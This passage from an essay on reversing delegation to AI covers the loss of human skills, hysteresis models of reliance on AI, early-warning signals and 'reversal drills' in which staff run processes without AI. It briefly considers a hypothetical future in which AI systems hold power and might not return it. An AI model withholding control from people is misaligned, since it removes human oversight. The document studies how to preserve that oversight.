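In RAND's interview, Boudreaux named three such obstacles. Those who hold the power would have to return it, people might no longer have the skills, and the systems might be too deeply embedded to remove. He was describing a hypothetical future in which AI systems are in control. Past cases involve companies and governments instead, but they show what people needed to overcome each obstacle.

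Paris and Berlin both took back control of their water supply from private companies. Paris had delegated water distribution to two companies in the 1980s. It let their contracts expire at the end of 2009, and a public company took over the next day. Paris didn't need the companies' consent because the contracts had an end date. Berlin had sold almost half of its water company in 1999 and paid about €1.2 billion to buy the shares back in 2012 and 2013.

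The companies in both cities obeyed the law, but Burma's army did not. In 1958 the prime minister invited the army to form a temporary government, and the army handed power back after an election in 1960. In 1962 it seized power and kept it for almost half a century. Returning delegated power once therefore doesn't guarantee that the holder will give it up again, and an end date helps only if someone can enforce it.

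When the United States set out to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it had lost the skills to make one of their materials, a classified substance code-named Fogbank. A plant in Tennessee had stopped making it around 1989. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material didn't come out right. They eventually found that the original raw material had contained an impurity that Fogbank needed and that modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known this, so even perfect notes from them would have left it out.

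The United States did make Fogbank again after years of work, so this loss belongs in the costly and slow categories. Britain had an easier remedy when it ran short of submarine designers after a long gap between two classes of nuclear submarine. It brought in help from Electric Boat, an American shipbuilder that had kept designing them. A hospital could similarly borrow buyers from another hospital, unless all the others had delegated purchasing too.

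In 2012, outside contractors did about 90 percent of General Motors' computing work. The company set out to do about 90 percent of the work itself within about three years, and it hired some 3,000 people from its main contractor, Hewlett-Packard, many of whom already worked on its systems. It regained control by changing who ran the systems, while continuing to use them. A hospital might likewise keep its agent for paperwork and take back only the choice of suppliers. But it could not hire people from the vendor who had been making that choice, because the agent would have been making it.

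### When training has to restart

The skills barrier is the easiest to quantify. Suppose AI takes over a profession's work, and the profession then loses 4 percent of its experts a year and trains no new ones. Suppose also that resuming the work would require 60 percent of the original number of experts, and that training an expert takes seven years.

After t years, the share of experts left is 0.96^t, which falls to 60 percent after about 12.5 years. New experts must be ready by then, so training has to restart seven years earlier, by about year 5.5, when about 80 percent of the experts remain. Output has not suffered, because AI is doing the work, so customers and managers would see no sign that the deadline had arrived.

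The number of experts at which training must restart follows from a short formula:

Warning level = share needed ÷ (1 − yearly loss)^(years of training)

With the original figures, this is 0.60 ÷ 0.96^7, or about 0.80. Each of the other rows below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Experts fall to the share needed after | Training must restart by | Experts left at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
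| Original figures | 12.5 years | Year 5.5 | 80% |
| Loss of 6% a year | 8.3 years | Year 1.3 | 93% |
| Loss of 8% a year | 6.1 years | Almost a year before it stopped | – |
| Training takes 10 years | 12.5 years | Year 2.5 | 90% |
| Work needs 70% of experts | 8.7 years | Year 1.7 | 93% |

Raising the yearly loss from 4 to 6 percent brings the deadline forward by more than four years. At 8 percent the warning level is above 100 percent, so the profession could not safely stop training at all.

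The original figures are also optimistic because they treat every remaining expert as fully skilled. If the experts who stay lose 2 percent of their ability each year from lack of practice, the deadline moves from year 5.5 to about year 1.4, when 95 percent of experts still have their jobs. Retirements may come in waves, so a profession with many members in their early sixties could look stable until it suddenly shrank.

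The number of experts measures what people could do rather than how much they use AI, and it can give warning years ahead. It doesn't show who gained the control that the experts lost. A professional body could inflate the number by keeping people on its register who no longer practise, so the count should include only those who have recently passed a test without AI.

### Hysteresis

Restarting the training may not be enough if people no longer have a reason to learn the work. Hysteresis means that returning to earlier conditions does not restore the earlier state. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* gives the standard example of a shallow lake that turns from clear to murky as fertiliser and other nutrients wash into it. Once algae have replaced the water plants, the nutrients may have to fall far below their previous level before the water clears.

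*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) shows how the same thing could happen to a group of workers. In the model, each person works either alone or with AI and sometimes copies a peer's choice, more often when that peer is doing better. The value of work done alone equals the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Work done with AI has a fixed value, the same for everyone. Skill grows when people work alone and fades when they work with AI.

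If people also occasionally pick a way of working at random, AI use becomes widespread once the value of AI-assisted work rises above 0.82, but collapses only when that value falls below 0.48. Between these values, the group can stay mostly independent or mostly reliant on AI, depending on its history. Someone who goes back to working alone starts with little skill, does badly at first and attracts few imitators.

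A temporary period of low AI prices can therefore have permanent effects. Lambiotte raises the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as low prices might, and then returns it to 0.6. People go back to working alone if the increase is short, but they keep relying on AI if it lasts about 16 time units. If people reconsidered their choice about once a week, about four months of low prices would be enough.

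A group's return to independent work depends more on how fast people relearn than on how fast they forget. In a simpler version of the model, without the random choices, a fully reliant group returns only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises this threshold to 0.49, while changing the speed of forgetting doesn't change it. Faster forgetting does make it easier for a group to become reliant. A hospital that can't stop its buyers' skills from fading could still make it easier for them to work independently again by keeping good teachers and a record of past decisions.

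The model also implies that monitoring average skill is not enough. Lambiotte started several groups with the same average skill and 70 percent of people using AI, and they ended in opposite states. The skill of people who still worked alone influenced the outcome about three times as much as the skill of AI users. An auditor should therefore measure unaided skill separately for people who use AI and people who work alone.

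Other models give similar results under different assumptions. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds hysteresis only when the loss of skill outweighs the opposing effect of AI-assisted work becoming less distinctive as more people use AI. Battu's *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (2026) finds that people can remain stuck at a low level of ability after AI use has been reversed, but that AI which supports their own exploration has the opposite effect. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies the knowledge that a community shares and that individual learning maintains. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, its model has a tipping point, and people can be worse off with very accurate AI agents than with modestly accurate ones because they stop learning.

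Many of the models agree partly because they all assume that relying on AI reduces skill or learning. None shows that a real profession has passed a point of no return. *The enrichment paradox* predicts that skill returns far more slowly than it disappears, but describes its own threshold as a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. The Norwegian doctors performed about as well after losing AI as they did before they had it, which is a small piece of evidence against that hypothesis.

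### Slow recovery as a warning

If tipping points like these exist, slower recovery from small shocks may warn that one is near, because the forces that pull a system back to normal often weaken as it approaches a tipping point. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a ball in a bowl. The shallower the bowl, the longer a nudged ball takes to roll back to the bottom.

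Researchers rarely see a single shock followed by an undisturbed recovery, so they look for signs of slow recovery in ordinary fluctuations. If half of any disturbance in the hospital's order backlog disappears each day, the correlation between one day's deviation from normal and the next day's is 0.5. If only a tenth disappears each day, the correlation is 0.9, and disturbances pile up, which makes the variance of the backlog about four times as large. Rising correlation and rising variance are the two most common warning signals.

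Early warning signals of a tipping point work only if the system approaches it gradually and someone measures the right quantity often and for a long time. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, simulated collapsing honey bee colonies and found no reliable signal in a year of data, however often they sampled it. With a much longer record, the signals took about 1,600 days (more than four years) to become detectable.

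They then tested ten real hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the variance of the daily hive temperature scored 0.32 and its day-to-day correlation 0.48. The average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57. Ten hives are too few to rank the indicators, but here a fall in the average was at least as useful as the variance or the correlation.

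The published record looks much better than that. Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that had applied warning signals to real data, of which about 68 percent reported success and 3 percent reported failure. But most of these studies examined systems already known to have tipped, and journals prefer positive results. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why hindsight is a problem. They simulated systems that shifted by chance, with no tipping point approaching, and found that common signals often gave a warning anyway.

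Early warning signals look less reliable in tests that include stable systems. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes and found that most signals did no better than chance. One version of a machine learning model detected 92 percent of the approaching transitions in monthly data but correctly identified only 20 percent of the records with no transition. Another version detected only 12 percent of the transitions but correctly identified 77 percent of the records without one.

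In simulations reported by *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), signals tuned to catch 90 percent of real transitions gave false alarms in about half of the stable cases. Suppose 10 of a hospital group's 100 departments were about to lose the ability to work without AI. A signal with that record would flag nine of them and about 45 of the other 90, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

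Slower recovery is probably harder to use as a warning sign in organisations than in lakes. Organisations often change in jumps, for example when a manager widens an agent's permissions overnight, and Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that not every sudden shift comes with slower recovery. Few workplaces have four years of comparable data, because each software update changes what the data mean. A more basic problem is that the signal would move in the wrong direction if the agent cleared backlogs faster than people did, because the hospital would recover from shocks more quickly even as its staff lost the ability to cope alone.

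Dakos and colleagues say the most direct measure of slowing down is the time a system takes to return to normal after a known shock. They add that in nature it is often unclear when the shock began or what normal was. An organisation can avoid both difficulties by creating its own shock.

### Reversal drills

In a reversal drill, an organisation runs a delegated process without AI for a set period and records time, errors and cost. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires expertise, institutional knowledge and working procedures for making decisions together. A timed takeover shows whether the staff on duty can place the next urgent orders. A week-long drill also shows whether they can keep the process running, whether the supplier contracts are where staff expect them to be, and whether anyone still has the passwords.

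Suppose the hospital handles 300 orders a day, 120 of them urgent, and has kept five buyers. An outside auditor picks a week, and the hospital stops the agent from placing orders that week. The buyers deal with urgent orders first. From Monday to Friday they process 80, 100, 130, 140 and 150 orders. The urgent backlog peaks at 60 on Tuesday and is gone by Friday evening, while 900 routine orders are left for when the agent resumes. A second reviewer checks the week's orders for errors, and the hospital adds up the overtime and late deliveries.

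A year later, the buyers manage only 60 orders on Monday and 100 on Friday. The urgent backlog grows every day and reaches 200. The agent performed perfectly all year, so ordinary reports would not have shown the buyers' decline. If the hospital can't safely leave urgent orders waiting for a week, delegation that was once hard to reverse can no longer be reversed in time.

Some organisations have gone through something similar without planning to. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and fully restoring the systems took about four months. The service kept treating patients partly because many of its staff could still work on paper. A planned drill can test whether staff still have that ability at much lower risk, because the hospital can end the drill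 at any time.

Drills do well on most of the four criteria. They measure what people can do, regardless of how much AI is used, and repeated drills reveal a decline before an emergency does. They can also show where control has gone. Before a drill starts, the auditor may learn that the hospital needs the vendor's permission to stop the agent, or that nobody can say who may order the drill. Managers could manipulate the result by choosing a quiet week or stocking up in advance, so an outsider should set the date. Drills can't show whether those in power would agree to a permanent return to human control, because everyone expects a drill to end.

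*The enrichment paradox* also proposes "fire drills" against AI failure, but this drill would be expensive because it takes a week, not the few minutes of an ordinary fire drill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm in which keeping workers involved lowers output now but preserves their skill for later. So part of the money spent on a drill goes toward training. The hospital could also spend less by testing one category of drugs at a time, or by having buyers make their own decisions on paper while the agent keeps placing the real orders. The paper version is safer, but it doesn't test whether suppliers would answer the buyers' calls. A full drill is worth its cost mainly where a failure would do serious harm before people could relearn the work.

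A harder objection is that people never ran some of the processes that AI now runs. No team ever compared 5,000 suppliers every night or checked each of a bank's card payments for fraud within a second, so asking staff to do these tasks by hand would show only that they can't.

Verbruggen's definition of reversibility helps here because it concerns restoring what a system does rather than exactly how it did it. The hospital needs people to be able to get safe drugs from suppliers they have chosen, perhaps from a list of 50 that they review every month, without having to compare 5,000. The bank could fall back on a few simple rules, such as holding large payments to new accounts, and accept more fraud for a while. A drill would test this reduced service and measure how much worse it is.

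The fallback also has to be independent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or information. A second AI agent from another vendor might run on the same underlying model, and although it could keep the orders moving, it would not return the choice of suppliers to people. For a process with no human version, the organisation should design and test a fallback before it adopts the AI, while it can still decide not to.
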